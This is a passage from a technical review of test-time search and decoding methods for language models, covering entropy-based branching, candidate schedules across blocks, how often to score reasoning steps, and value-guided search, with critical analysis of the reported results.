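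With four surviving solutions and four continuations each, ordinary beam search generates 16 candidates per step. If the model is uncertain in only one of those solutions, entropy-gated branching generates seven candidates, four from that solution and one from each of the other three. The method returns to the uncertain token to branch, so the four candidates share all the text before that token and differ from there on.

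The researchers tested six small models, each on three mathematics and two finance exams. Entropy-gated branching was more accurate than ordinary beam search in 20 of the 30 combinations, equally accurate in two and less accurate in eight. It also ran 31% to 75% faster. It was more accurate on all five exams with Qwen3 8B, but on only one with Llama 3.2 1B. Getting similar or better accuracy from less computation is stronger evidence for using uncertainty than Li and colleagues' comparison with full stops. However, the program also removed duplicate candidates and changed the sampling temperature at uncertain points, so the gains may not be due only to where it branched.

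*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) varies the number of branches with the next token's entropy, up to a maximum. By default, it scores text by its length-adjusted probability under the base model rather than by a reward.

### Choosing an entropy threshold

An entropy threshold that works for one model and task may give blocks of the wrong length for another. *Believe Your Model* (2026) took a threshold of 0.672 from earlier work on reasoning and found that it made the steps far too short. The researchers added a minimum of 200 tokens per step, and they consider blank lines better step boundaries for reasoning tasks. Li, Callanan and colleagues advise tuning the threshold on separate problems for each domain. They measure entropy in bits, so their values must be divided by 1.44 to compare them with thresholds in nats.

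*PRPO* (2026), a training method, splits a finished response at its five highest-entropy tokens instead of using an absolute threshold, and drops any cut less than ten tokens from the previous one. This controls the number of pieces directly, but those five tokens can't be identified until the response is complete. During decoding, a minimum block length together with a cap would give some of the same control.

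*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026), another study of training, found that cutting responses based on token probabilities worked better than cutting at line breaks or every 200 tokens for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At the same probability threshold, larger models generally produced shorter pieces, so changing the base model can change the block length even if the settings stay the same. The better training results are only indirect evidence for decoding, because training uses the pieces to assign credit to parts of a finished response, whereas blockwise selection also needs them to produce useful alternatives.

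### The missing comparison at equal compute

None of these experiments compares fixed lengths, sentence ends and uncertain tokens while using the same amount of computation for each. Li and colleagues compared full stops with entropy-based cuts, but the two methods used very different numbers of model calls. Shen and colleagues kept the number of candidates fixed but didn't test entropy-based cuts. The comparison in *STARS* includes fixed and entropy-based cuts, but its speed test involved almost no selection.

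Blockwise best-of-n would suit a test of these cutting rules, because it generates about n times as many tokens as the final response contains, whichever rule is used. Researchers would keep the base model, scorer and candidate count the same, and adjust each rule until the average block lengths matched. Adding a version with random cuts and the same spread of block lengths would show whether the position of the cuts matters or only the variation in block length. A judge that played no part in the selection would then compare the responses.

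If blocks vary in length, the program would also have to correct for an ordinary reward model's tendency to favour longer candidates. It could subtract the average score for each length before choosing, much as Cascade Reward Sampling raises its threshold along the response. Running time would have to be measured separately, with many responses per batch, because two rules that generate the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time.

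## Should early blocks get more candidates than later ones?

Blockwise best-of-n normally samples the same number of candidates for every block. AdaSearch, by Quamar and colleagues, keeps the block length and the total number of candidates fixed but varies how many each block gets, following a schedule set in advance. A decaying schedule puts most of the candidates at the start of the response, a growing schedule puts most of them at the end, and a uniform schedule is ordinary blockwise best-of-n.

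The argument for giving early blocks more candidates is that the opening sets the direction of a response. For example, a reply to a harmful request usually refuses or complies in its first sentence, and the later text mostly follows from that.

### Six candidates for the opening

Quamar and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a pep talk for a teenager who feels worthless and wants to quit school. The response has four blocks, and the budget is 12 candidates. The schedule [3, 3, 3, 3] samples three candidates for each block, while [6, 3, 2, 1] samples six for the first block and only one for the last. The six openings and their scores are:

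| Opening | Score |
|---|---|
| "I'm proud you spoke up" | 0.92 |
| "Courage shows already" | 0.85 |
| "School feels useless now" | 0.70 |
| A fact about migrating whales | 0.60 |
| "Stop whining and work harder" | 0.35 |
| Advice to quit school | 0.05 |

With all six candidates, the program keeps the opening that scores 0.92. In the illustration, the uniform schedule happens to miss the two best openings and keeps the one that scores 0.70. Three openings picked at random from these six would give that result only 15% of the time, and their best score would average 0.85. The three extra candidates therefore raise the best score by about 0.07 on average, rather than the 0.22 in the illustration. However, the program then has to use whatever the base model writes in the last block.

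### Do candidates differ more at the start?

Extra candidates help most in blocks where the candidates differ most in quality. Quamar and colleagues measured the variance of the reward model's scores at each of four block positions, on 50 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. The variance fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by over 75% by the fourth. They attribute this to the base model being less certain about how to begin a response than how to continue it.

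A simpler possible cause is that candidates for later blocks share more of their text. Candidates for the fourth block share three quarters of it, so a scorer that rates the whole text may give them similar scores for that reason alone. If the scorer just averaged the quality of the blocks so far, the variance would be 75% lower at the second block and 94% lower at the fourth than at the first, even if every block contributed equally to the final quality. Scoring errors may also be larger for openings, which would add to the variance there without making extra candidates more useful.

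Even if the variance reflects real differences in value, it supports only a mild decrease in candidates from early to later blocks. The next table, calculated for this reference, uses the earlier toy model with independent blocks and a perfect scorer, but sets the variances of the four blocks in the ratio 100 : 54 : 37 : 25. The third value, 37, is a guess between its neighbours. The KL bound is the sum of k(n) over the blocks.

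| Schedule | Candidates per block | KL bound (nats) | Gain compared with uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.73 | – |
| Mild decay | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 1.69 | +2% |
| Steep decay | 6, 3, 2, 1 | 1.58 | −7% |
| Uniform | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 9.74 | – |
| Linear decay | 42, 34, 26, 18 | 9.56 | +0.5% |
| Exponential decay | 64, 32, 16, 8 | 8.71 | −3% |
| Exponential growth | 8, 16, 32, 64 | 8.71 | −11% |

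Steep schedules do worse because each extra candidate in a block adds less than the one before. Going from 30 candidates to 64 raises a block's gain by 15%, while going from 30 to 8 lowers it by 30%. The best schedule in this model gives each block candidates roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of its values. For a total of 120 candidates, that is about [42, 31, 26, 21], which is close to linear decay.

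Uneven schedules have lower KL bounds because k(n) grows more slowly as n rises. A uniform schedule with 23 candidates per block has the same bound as exponential decay and gains 3% less. But reversing a schedule doesn't change its bound, so the bound is no reason to prefer decay to growth.

The strongest reason for steep decay is that a good opening can improve everything the base model writes after it. The toy model leaves out this effect, and experiments are needed to determine whether it is large enough to justify steep decay.

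### How much did the schedule add?

Quamar and colleagues tested eight models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on 300 prompts from each of four datasets. Anthropic's dialogue data and HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, tested harmlessness. The other two were IMDb film reviews, which the model had to continue positively, and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 compared each guided response with an unguided one and had to pick a winner.

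Every schedule spread 120 candidates over four blocks. The three decaying schedules were the linear and exponential ones in the table above and a "quadratic" one, [60, 36, 16, 8]. The growing schedules used the same allocations in reverse order. The main result for decay is the average of the three decaying schedules.

For Mistral 7B on HarmfulQA, decay won 90.67% of comparisons and best-of-30 won 83.00%. However, the uniform schedule won 90.33%, so nearly all of the improvement came from selecting in blocks. On GSM8K, the same model won 77.22% with decay, 74.33% with the uniform schedule and 53.67% with best-of-30. The averages over all eight models show the same pattern:

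| Dataset | Best-of-30 | Growth | Uniform | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | 70.5% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| HarmfulQA | 79.1% | 83.3% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| IMDb | 80.8% | 80.2% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K | 55.1% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.4% |

The uniform schedule beat best-of-30 by 4 to 8 points, and the decaying schedule added another 1 to 2. The decaying schedule beat the uniform one in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset and tied in one, so it may have a small real advantage.

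The individual figures are too noisy to be good evidence about the best shape. Exponential and quadratic decay differ by only four candidates in each of the first two blocks, so they should perform almost identically. Yet Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate on HarmfulQA was 95.34% with the exponential schedule and 83.61% with the quadratic one. On GSM8K, the average over all eight models was 67.9% with exponential decay and 63.3% with quadratic, a larger gap than between decay and uniform schedules. A separate test of exponential schedules found the best results when each block got 40% to 60% as many candidates as the one before.

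The design of the harmlessness tests also favours early selection. GPT-4.1 judged only which response was less harmful, so a refusal in the first block could determine the result. Later blocks might matter more in a test of helpfulness.

### Was the computation equal?

With 32-token blocks, 120 candidates total 3,840 generated tokens, the same as 30 complete responses of 128 tokens. The GSM8K experiments used 64-token blocks and a 256-token limit, which doubles both totals. Although the methods generate equal amounts of text, the blockwise ones make 120 scorer calls and best-of-30 makes 30. The extra calls matter little with the small reward model used for dialogue, but more with the 7-billion-parameter scorer used for mathematics.

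The schedules also sample the same total number of candidates only if responses run to the length limit. If a response ends in its second block, exponential decay has sampled 96 candidates, the uniform schedule 60 and exponential growth 24. Decay therefore uses more computation than the other schedules on short responses, which could explain part of its lead.

The methods also drifted different distances from the base model. The KL bound is 2.43 nats for best-of-30 and 8.71 to 9.74 nats for the blockwise schedules. Some of the blockwise advantage may come from moving further from the base model, and a comparison at equal KL divergence would remove that part.

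### Where decay did not win

On GSM8K with Pythia 6.9B, an old and weak model, the win rates against the model's own unguided answers were 19.11% for decay, 21.67% for best-of-30 and 23.67% for quadratic growth. Taken literally, these figures mean that guided answers lost about four comparisons in five. Quamar and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to reason, but that would explain low accuracy, not a low win rate against the same model. The GSM8K results therefore need more caution than the others.

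The reward scores don't match the judge's ranking either. For DeepSeek 7B on HarmfulQA, the average reward was 0.23 with decay, 0.22 with growth, 0.21 with best-of-30 and 0.20 with the uniform schedule. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the win rate was 86.67% for the uniform schedule, 83.67% for growth and 78.00% for best-of-30. Differences of 0.01 in reward may be noise, but a higher reward can't explain why uniform blocks had a higher win rate than best-of-30 here.

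### Schedules for beam search

AdaBeam applies the same idea to beam search. Each number in the schedule sets both how many partial responses the program keeps in a round and how many continuations it samples from each one kept in the previous round. With [6, 3, 2, 1], the program starts with six openings and keeps them all. It then samples three continuations of each and keeps the best three of the 18, and so on down to one response.

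The schedule [6, 3, 2, 1] takes 6 + 18 + 6 + 2 = 32 candidates, while [3, 3, 3, 3] takes 30, so schedules with equal sums need adjusting to use the same number of candidates. Quamar and colleagues made this adjustment and tested four models on Anthropic's dialogue data. On average, the decaying schedule, which gives early blocks more candidates, won 82.2% of comparisons, the uniform schedule won 78.7%, and the growing schedule won 75.0%.

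The lead over uniform was 3.5 points, compared with 0.6 points for AdaSearch on the same four models. Keeping several candidates after the early blocks may explain the difference, because it lets the program wait for more text before choosing an opening. However, *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that widening the beam left accuracy flat or lowered it on several models.

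### When later blocks matter more

Quamar and colleagues acknowledge that the best schedule depends on the task, giving a plot twist in a story and the final return statement in a piece of code as examples. Suppose a program is correct up to its last block, where the base model returns the wrong variable 20% of the time. Sampling three candidates for that block instead of one, with a scorer that recognises the mistake, reduces the failure rate from 20% to 0.8%.

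For conversation, the evidence better supports giving extra candidates to the first half of a response than to only the first few words. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on full and truncated responses, then tested how often the models scored the better of two answers higher. On one dataset, accuracy was 75.9% after training on full responses, 76.4% with only the first 40% of each response, and 69.9% with the first quarter. A schedule that does nearly all its selection in the first of four blocks could therefore miss useful differences in the second.

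They also generated the opening tokens with a preference-tuned model and the rest with its untuned version, which gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than blending the two models throughout. However, Qi and colleagues warn that steering only the opening may improve scores while moving responses further from what people value.

In mathematics, it can be hard for a model to recover from a bad first step. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, found that accuracy dropped by 40% on average when the first step pointed to a wrong answer. They then sampled 64 openings of 512 tokens, finished only the 16 that a process reward model rated highest, and took a majority vote. This was roughly as accurate as a vote among 64 full solutions and used less than 30% of the tokens. It is an extreme form of front-loading because the reward model selects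 candidates only once, early on. Openings of 256 tokens worked less well, probably because they held too little reasoning to judge. In *First-Step Advantage* (2023), GPT-4 wrote only the first step for Mistral 7B, which improved Mistral's results on GSM8K problems of every length from two to eight steps.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether early mistakes do more damage than late ones. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) replaced mathematical operators in partly written solutions. An early replacement reduced accuracy by 69.67% and one in the final step by 80.80%. The paper attributes the difference to the model having more chance to recover from early errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found the opposite order, with 33.5% of early errors carrying through to the answer, compared with 27.4% of middle ones and 22.5% of late ones. It also found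 that task difficulty mattered more than position.

Such tests measure how much damage a mistake does after it occurs. The value of extra candidates also depends on how often the base model makes the mistake and whether the scorer detects it. A fixed schedule can't adjust to either, whereas Cascade Reward Sampling, described in the previous section, keeps sampling until a block scores well enough.

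### Spreading effort across prompts

A program serving several prompts can also give more candidates to some prompts than to others. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) do this for complete responses in *AdaBoN*. In their example, a sampled response succeeds 95% of the time for one prompt and 5% of the time for another. With 25 samples each, the expected number of prompts with at least one success is 1.72. If the program instead samples ten responses to each prompt and gives the other 30 samples to whichever prompt still lacks a success, the expected number rises to 1.87.

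With real reward models, their method uses the early samples to estimate each prompt's reward distribution. It then assigns the remaining samples one at a time, each to the prompt where it should raise the best reward most. The main tests used batches of five prompts with an average budget of 120 responses per prompt, 90 of which were used for the estimates. Across 12 pairs of base and reward models, the method's median win rate against equal allocation was between 54% and 62%, and it was competitive even when equal allocation had a 20% larger budget. The same reward model selected the responses and decided the wins, so these results show that the method searches more efficiently for high-reward responses, but the answers may not be better.

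This method needs a batch of prompts, while AdaSearch works on one prompt at a time. Raman and colleagues use two stages so that they can generate the responses within each stage in parallel. Applying the procedure separately to every block would add another wait in each round.

A third option is to divide the budget among competing answers to the same prompt. *Every Rollout Counts* (2025) studies this for reasoning problems, using a process reward model's scores to decide how many continuations each partial solution gets.

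## How often should a long chain of reasoning be checked?

Written solutions to mathematics problems usually have a blank line between steps, so a program that works block by block can divide them there. Output from models trained to reason at length is harder to divide, since it may run to thousands of tokens with no clear breaks. For mathematics, the scorer is instead either a process reward model, which rates steps, or a value model, which predicts how likely the base model is to reach the right answer from the current text. Answers are again checked against an answer key rather than by a judge.

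### A correct step can lead nowhere

A step can be free of mistakes and still not advance the solution, as when the base model restates the problem or lists its constraints. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, therefore combine the two kinds of scorer. One estimates the chance that the new step is correct, the other the chance that the base model will reach the right answer after it, and the program multiplies the two. With invented numbers:

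| Next step | Step is correct | Right answer follows | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Try a substitution that simplifies the equation | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A scorer that checked only for mistakes would choose the restatement.

The program accepts a proposed step with a probability equal to the product, or to a power of it for stronger guidance. If it rejects the step, it samples another, up to five in all. If it rejects all five, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher products. It writes several solutions this way and takes a majority vote on their final answers. Fadeeva and colleagues chose random acceptance because always keeping the top-scoring steps can mean keeping only steps that a noisy scorer overrates. They report higher average accuracy than either voting or beam search. But at the standard strength, the program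 rejected all five proposals in about 46% of steps, so nearly half of its choices came from the fallback rule.

### Checking every g steps

Scoring every step may be more than a solution needs. The researchers behind *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* found that over half of the score changes across two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range. Their method, Variable-Granularity Search (VG-Search), scores only every g steps. It keeps w partial solutions and works in rounds:

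1. The scorer rates w × m candidates, and the program keeps the best w.
2. The base model extends each survivor by g − 1 steps, with no scoring.
3. The base model writes m alternative versions of the next step for each survivor, which brings the number of candidates back to w × m.
4. The program returns to the first stage, until the solutions are complete.

With two survivors, two alternatives and g = 3, for example, the program keeps two of four candidates, extends each by two steps, then writes two versions of the following step for each. For a solution of L steps, the totals are

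generated steps = (L/g) · w · (g − 1 + m)

scorer calls = (L/g) · w · m

The table applies these formulas to a 12-step solution with w = 4 and m = 4.

| Interval g | Rounds | Steps generated | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 192 | 192 |
| 2 | 6 | 120 | 96 |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 64 |
| 4 | 3 | 84 | 48 |
| 12 | 1 | 60 | 16 |

At g = 1 there is nothing to extend, so the method is ordinary beam search over steps. When g equals the length of the solution, the paper describes the method as best-of-n, but its formulas don't quite match that description. For a 12-step solution, best-of-16 would generate 192 steps, whereas VG-Search at g = 12 generates 60 because it writes 16 first steps, keeps four and completes only those. This is closer to best-of-4 with selected first steps. The experiments used intervals from 1 to 4 and ran best-of-n separately.

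VG-Search with g = 3 also differs from blockwise best-of-n with three-step blocks because it generates alternatives only for the last step, rather than several versions of the whole block. A larger g therefore reduces the amount of generated text as well as the number of scorer calls. Most of the savings come from generating less text, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of checking less often.

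### Accuracy and compute

The main test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model and a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model on 500 problems from the MATH dataset. The researchers chose g on 250 separate problems. They compared VG-Search with beam search, best-of-n and diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which runs several smaller beam searches independently. The last column compares VG-Search's estimated compute with beam search's.

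| Candidates (n) | Best-of-n | Beam search | DVTS | VG-Search | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 49% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 49% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% | 41% |

VG-Search's lead over DVTS is two to five problems out of 500, which could be chance. The saving in compute is a stronger result. The 3.6-point gain over best-of-n in the abstract comes from choosing g on the test problems, and the largest gain with g chosen in advance is 3.2 points. All the methods, including best-of-n, chose the final answer by majority vote rather than by keeping the highest-scoring solution.

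The accuracies are measured, but the compute figures come from a formula that counts each scorer call as one token. The published totals imply steps of about 40 tokens, all of which the scorer reads. Counting those tokens would add about 21% to the compute of every method that scores the full text, so the relative compute savings would hardly change.

The formula matters more when the scorers differ in size. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter scorer used every two steps reached higher accuracy at large compute budgets than a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer used at every step. With four alternatives per survivor, the larger scorer's search takes about 37% less compute under the paper's formula for the same number of survivors. If both scorers process every token, the two searches take about the same compute. Using a better scorer less often may still be the right choice, but the advantage is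 smaller than the paper's curves suggest.

### When is sparser checking better?

The best interval depended on the base model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checking every three steps gave the highest accuracy on MATH at larger budgets. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, paired with the 7-billion-parameter scorer, did best with a check every two steps and got worse with a check every four. Llama 3.2 3B, which has no special training in mathematics, did best on MATH with a check at every step. A stronger model more often writes several correct steps in a row, so an extra check is less likely to catch a mistake.

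With larger budgets, it was also better to check less often. Scoring every step was usually safer when there were few candidates. Having more candidates makes it more likely that a correct partial solution is kept even with fewer checks, and the computation saved can be used to keep more partial solutions.

The effect of difficulty is less clear. On MATH, the hardest problems often needed a check every one or two steps at low budgets to keep at least 95% of the accuracy of checking every step. But on the harder AIME competition problems, checking less often tended to work better at medium and high budgets for all three base models. The researchers suggest that AIME needs broader exploration or that the scorers are less reliable there. Harder problems give the base model more chances to go wrong, but more checks won't help if the scorer can't recognise the mistakes.

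The version of VG-Search in the table sets g separately for each difficulty level, using the MATH dataset's labels. New questions have no such labels, so a real system would have to estimate their difficulty. The interval also stays the same throughout a solution, even if one part is routine and the next is hard.

### GRACE and the opposite meaning of g

*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) also uses g for the frequency of checks, but a larger g means checking more often in its framework, GRACE, and less often in VG-Search. In GRACE, g runs from 0, where the scorer rates only the complete solution, to 1, where it rates every step. Checking a 12-step solution every three steps is g = 3 in VG-Search and g = 1/3 in GRACE.

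GRACE assumes that finer checking always makes the scorer more accurate and that its cost rises in proportion to g. A fixed budget therefore has to pay for either more candidates or better checks. If half of all sampled solutions are correct, four candidates include a correct one 94% of the time and eight do so 99.6% of the time. Extra candidates soon add little, so it is plausible that a large budget is better spent on checking. Krasniqi and colleagues' main theorem turns this into a threshold, with fine checking better above it and coarse checking better below:

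C* = [ c₁ · (a₁ − a₀) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1) ] · [ 1 − (1 − d)^N₀ ] / [ d · (G + c₀)² ]

Here G is the compute needed to generate a solution, c₀ is the fixed compute needed to check it, and c₁ is the extra compute needed to check every step. The scorer's accuracy is a₀ with the coarsest checking and a₁ with the finest, and d is the chance that a sampled solution is correct. The paper doesn't define N₀, which appears to be a reference number of candidates.

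The formula can't be right, because its result depends on the unit of cost. With G + c₀ = 500 tokens, c₁ = 100 tokens, accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, d = 0.5 and N₀ = 8, counting in tokens gives a threshold of 0.0004 tokens, so any budget would favour fine checking. Counting in thousands of tokens gives 0.4 thousand, or 400 tokens. The formula also raises the threshold when fine checking improves accuracy more, although that should make fine checking worthwhile at a smaller budget.

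Difficulty is reversed too. The paper calls d "difficulty", but a higher d means an easier problem. The threshold falls as d rises, so the formula favours fine checking on easy problems, while the text claims the opposite. The expression for overall success, from which the theorem starts, has its own flaw:

success = 1 − (1 − d)^N · (1 − S)

where S is the chance that the scorer selects a correct solution from N candidates. If the scorer never did so, S would be 0 and success should be 0 as well. With d = 0.5 and four candidates, the expression gives 94%.

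The experiments are separate from the theorem and need their own assessment. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, Krasniqi and colleagues report these accuracies on easy and hard MATH problems:

| Problems | Candidates | Best-of-n, scoring complete solutions | Beam search, scoring every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Easy | 32 | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Hard | 4 | 41.2% | 43.8% |
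| Hard | 32 | 55.4% | 63.1% |

Step-by-step checking helped on hard problems, and its advantage grew with the budget. On easy problems it did worse at both budgets, although the text says it did better on both kinds of problem at the larger budget. The two columns use different scorers and search methods, so the frequency of checks isn't the only possible cause of these differences.

The adaptive policy, GRACE-Adapt, estimates a problem's difficulty with a small model, calculates the best g from the success formula, and generates as many complete solutions as the budget allows. It then returns the one with the highest score. Because it finishes every solution it starts, finer checking can improve the final choice but can't reduce the amount of text generated or redirect a solution that starts badly. Its reported accuracy was 78.5% on MATH, compared with 76.1% for beam search, and 36.7% on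 AIME, compared with 33.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The curves of the best g at each budget are theoretical predictions, not measurements.

GRACE says that larger budgets favour more frequent checking, while the VG-Search experiments mostly found that they favour less frequent checking. The methods use checks differently, so both could be true, but the VG-Search evidence is better because the experiments varied the interval between checks while keeping the base model and scorer fixed.

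### Blocks of thousands of tokens

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divided long reasoning into blocks of a fixed number of tokens instead of steps. A single response from the DeepSeek reasoning models they used typically has hundreds of line breaks, often between sentences of the same thought, so line breaks don't reliably separate steps. They trained a value model that can score a response at any point.

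To train the value model, they collected 14 solutions to each of about 50,000 problems, cut each solution at four random places, and had a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model continue from each cut. After filtering, they had 2.5 million examples from about 45,000 problems. The value model learned to predict from every position in a continuation whether it would end correctly, incorrectly or unfinished. This is the same idea as CD-FUDGE, with the answer key in place of a reward model.

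The search keeps half of its candidates after each block and samples two continuations of each survivor. It then chooses the final answer by a vote, weighting each solution by its value score. Wang and colleagues tried block lengths from 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 2024 AIME, at three budgets. Blocks of 4,096 tokens were best at all three, and accuracy fell with shorter blocks. Responses were limited to 16,384 tokens, so the best setting checked a solution at most four times.

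The exact best block length is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, which the researchers also used to choose the version of the value model. The decline with short blocks fits the earlier argument about scoring errors, since two 16-token pieces of a long solution rarely differ much in value. Frequent pruning may also mean that the surviving solutions share most of their text, which makes a vote among them less informative.

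Across four competitions with 30 problems each, the 1.5-billion-parameter base model gave these results:

| Method | Solutions per problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 1 | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 256 | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by value score | 256 | 43.2% |
| Search with 4,096-token blocks, then weighted vote | 256 | 45.7% |

The abstract gives the search budget as 64, but the results table gives 256. Most of the improvement came from sampling many solutions and voting, while selecting blocks added 2.5 points. Choosing blocks at random gave lower accuracy, so the value scores contributed to that gain. When the program returned the highest-scoring solution instead of taking a vote, block selection brought no clear benefit.

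Some of the gain may come from more responses finishing within the length limit. Up to half of the base model's responses hit that limit, often without an answer. Guided responses averaged 11,219 tokens instead of 12,793, and the value model had learned to detect responses that were likely to reach the limit.

The scorer had to suit the text it was scoring. Two 7-billion-parameter process reward models improved only slightly on a majority vote, probably because long reasoning differed from their training data. With search, they reached 40.2% and 41.6%, while an ordinary reward model trained on complete solutions from the new dataset reached 42.3%. With the value model as scorer, search beat a majority vote by 5.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter base model but by only 1.4 points for a 14-billion-parameter one, although the budgets also differed.

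Wang and colleagues call the computation for scoring negligible, at 0.024% of that for generation, but they too count each call to the value model as one token. Their value model is as large as the base model, so reading a complete solution takes about as much arithmetic as generating it, though reading is much faster because the processor handles many tokens at once. The comparison with a weighted vote is still fair, because a weighted vote also requires scoring every solution, but the claimed savings in computation over a plain majority vote are too large.

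### Letting a small model propose the steps

Another way to reduce the cost of each step is to have a smaller model write the candidates. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) do this with a small and a large model from the same family. The small model writes n versions of the next step, and each gets an adjusted score:

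adjusted score = r + λ · ln( p(step) / d(step) )

Here r is the process reward model's score, p and d are the probabilities that the large and small models give to the step, and λ is the temperature of soft best-of-n. The adjustment lowers the score of steps that the large model is less likely to write than the small model. The program picks one candidate by soft selection and keeps it if its adjusted score is at least 0.5. Otherwise the large model writes n versions of the step, and the program selects from those.

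In one solution, the small model rounded 233/43 (about 5.42) to 5.5. The process reward model gave this wrong step 0.998 out of 1, but the adjusted score was only 0.148. With λ = 0.05, that gap means the large model was about 24 million times less likely to write the step than the small one. The program rejected the step, and the large model wrote a correct replacement. The test can also reject correct steps that the large model would have worded differently.

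Geuter and colleagues report up to 28% less waiting time than when the large model writes all the candidates. That comparison uses the same n for both methods, but a user could choose a different n for each. The next table gives average accuracy on five sets of mostly mathematical and scientific questions for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The times are the reported seconds per step multiplied by the average number of steps.

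| Who writes the steps | Candidates | Accuracy | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 16 | 58.5% | 26 |
| Small model, with the large one as fallback | 4 | 65.2% | 15 |
| Small model, with the large one as fallback | 16 | 66.9% | 33 |
| Large model only | 1 | 67.5% | 14 |
| Large model only | 4 | 68.9% | 21 |

The large model writing a single candidate per step was faster than either fallback version and at least as accurate. Even with 256 candidates, the fallback method reached only 67.2% accuracy. It did better with the Qwen2.5-Math models, where four candidates gave 59.5% accuracy in about 4.6 seconds. The large model alone reached 58.2% in 3.6 seconds with one candidate and 61.3% in 5.8 seconds with four. By 256 candidates, the fallback method took longer per solution than the large model alone.

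Selection helped the weaker model more. Going from one candidate to 16 raised the small Qwen3 model's accuracy by 7.0 points and the large one's by 1.9. In the VG-Search experiments, a weaker base model similarly needed more frequent checks.

### Which lessons apply to helpfulness and safety?

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, separates steps that a program can check by running them from steps that a learned model scores. Helpfulness almost always falls into the second group, unlike mathematics, where a program can check some of the steps. A value model for helpfulness would be a prefix scorer like CD-FUDGE, and it would reproduce errors from the reward model used to train it. Developers also couldn't choose the checking interval by measured accuracy, so they would need human ratings or a separate judge.

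Voting relies on counting matching final answers, so it doesn't carry over well to chat, where replies to the same question are worded differently and have no final answer to count. This matters because Wang and colleagues found a clear benefit from block selection only when a vote followed it. Their preferred block length of 4,096 tokens doesn't transfer directly either, since most chat replies are much shorter and would fit in a single block.

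The reasons for checking less often are more general. Any scorer can give nearly the same rating to two successive pieces of text, and developers can measure how often this happens without an answer key. Fewer selections also mean less drift from the base model. Keeping the best half of the candidates after each of four blocks makes a randomly chosen survivor at most 16 times as likely as under the base model, so the KL divergence is at most 2.8 nats. With 16-token blocks over the same 16,384 tokens, the bound would be 710 nats, which is too high to be useful. Drift matters more for helpfulness, where a high score is weaker evidence of quality than a correct answer is.

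Safety can require checks at particular moments, whatever the best average interval. A reasoning model can correct a mistake before it gives its answer, but once a user has read dangerous instructions, a later correction can't undo that. *interwhen* (2026), a framework for checking reasoning models while they work, runs most checks in parallel with generation and interrupts only when it finds a violation. But when a model is about to use a tool that changes something, such as a file, the framework holds the action until the check is complete. A chat program could similarly generate long blocks and show each one only after it passes a safety check.
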